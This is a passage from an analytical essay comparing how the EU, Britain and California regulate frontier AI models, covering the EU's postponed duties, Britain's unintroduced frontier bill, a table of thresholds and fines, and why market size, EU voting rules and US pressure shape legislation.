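The postponed duties apply to thousands of companies across Europe, while most of the companies under the strictest rules for AI models are American. Colorado likewise delayed a law that would have burdened local employers and banks. Under the amendment, the act also no longer applies directly to machinery, and the Commission is required to write similar AI requirements under a separate machinery law. Machine building is one of the largest industries in Germany and Italy.

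The official reason for the delay is that technical standards and national regulators weren't ready. That is a good reason, and it didn't apply to the model rules, whose code of practice had existed for a year. So the omnibus fits the theory that politicians spare local industries, but the EU might have postponed the same duties even without a local industry to spare.

### Britain's missing bill

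Google DeepMind, which builds Google's Gemini models, is based in London, but its owner is in California. In its 2024 election campaign, Labour promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The new Labour government repeated the plan that July but had not introduced a frontier bill by early December 2026. Press reports in 2025 attributed the delay partly to ministers' wish to stay close to the Trump administration.

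A British government controls most of the House of Commons' timetable, so it can stop a bill by never introducing it. No vote has shown that most members want the bill, so it is uncertain whether this counts as an executive brake. The best evidence that they might want it is the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on November 18. The committee, seven of whose 11 members belong to the governing party, found ten gaps in Britain's rules, including no legal right to examine models, no duty to report incidents and no power to halt a release. The government's AI Security Institute tests models, but only with the companies' cooperation.

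| | European Union | Britain | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main developers with headquarters there | Mistral | Google DeepMind, a Google subsidiary | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta |
| Binding rules for frontier models | Since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | None | Since January 2026 |
| Training threshold for the strictest duties | 10^25 operations | None | 10^26 operations, plus $500 million in revenue |
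| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | None | $1 million per violation |
| Can officials order a model off the market? | Yes | No | No |

Ministers have sent conflicting signals. In September a spokesperson said the existing framework might not always be sufficient (Business Quarter, *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, 2026). In October the government proposed a clause in a cybersecurity bill that would let it inspect AI companies based anywhere and test their systems (Smith, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, 2026). On December 6 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that a British AI law could leave the country without access to the newest models, and that no single country could pass one (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, 2026). He opposed mandatory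 independent testing because the United States and China dominate frontier development (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026).

Reynolds fears that developers based outside Britain will stop selling there, whereas the usual fear, such as a California governor's, is that developers will leave. DeepMind's presence in Britain might also make ministers cautious, but Reynolds did not give that as a reason.

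A modest law probably wouldn't drive developers out of Britain. Britain has about 69 million people, so a developer facing the $100 million cost in the earlier example would stay if it earned about $1.45 per resident. The equivalent figure in Illinois was $8, and the state still required audits. A rule that could delay a release for months would cost developers more, and they might respond by launching later in Britain.

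### Size, habit and Washington

Market size is the most common explanation for the EU's willingness to regulate. The EU has about 450 million people, so in the same example it would need to be worth only about 22 cents per resident to a developer. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) predicted that some of the EU's AI rules would spread abroad, partly because of its market size, much as the California effect spreads state rules. Market size is a better explanation of why companies comply than of why politicians act, since Illinois acted with a far smaller market.

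The EU's habit of regulating may explain more. Its main job has been to keep one market open among countries that would otherwise write their own product rules, and the AI Act rests on its legal power to do so. It has regulated privacy, chemicals and cars in the same way. In March 2023 Germany, where carmakers and their suppliers employed about 780,000 people, held up the final vote on ending sales of new combustion cars from 2035. It gave way after the Commission promised a way to allow cars that run only on synthetic fuels. Germany won a concession but did not stop the law, and the same happened with AI eight months later, although Europe's car industry was huge and its AI industry tiny. The EU's voting rules, under which no single government has a veto, may therefore matter more than how many jobs an industry provides.

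The federal government can preempt state law but not European or British law, so it has to bargain with Europe or threaten it. A president can sue Illinois or withhold its grants but can't put tariffs on its exports. After the EU fined Google $1 billion in July under a separate law on digital markets, Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs, The Next Web reported. His administration has also used export controls to restrict a model based on Mythos, according to Bertuzzi, so Britain could lose access to a model even if its developer wanted to sell there.

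These differences make Europe a weak test of whether the absence of developers makes legislation easier. The EU and Britain differ in size, voting rules and dependence on the United States, and two cases are too few to separate the effects of these factors. American developers also lobbied hard in Brussels, so distance from the industry did not free legislators from its pressure. Strict European rules may even have contributed to the absence of developers by discouraging companies from starting there, although the industry had already clustered around San Francisco before the AI Act.

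It is also too early to judge whether a law that passed over home governments' objections will be enforced. If the Commission fines OpenAI or Anthropic and Trump responds with tariffs, the tariffs will hurt exporters such as German carmakers, which employ far more Europeans than AI developers do. The governments that tried to weaken the model rules in 2023 would then have a stronger reason to ask the Commission to limit enforcement.
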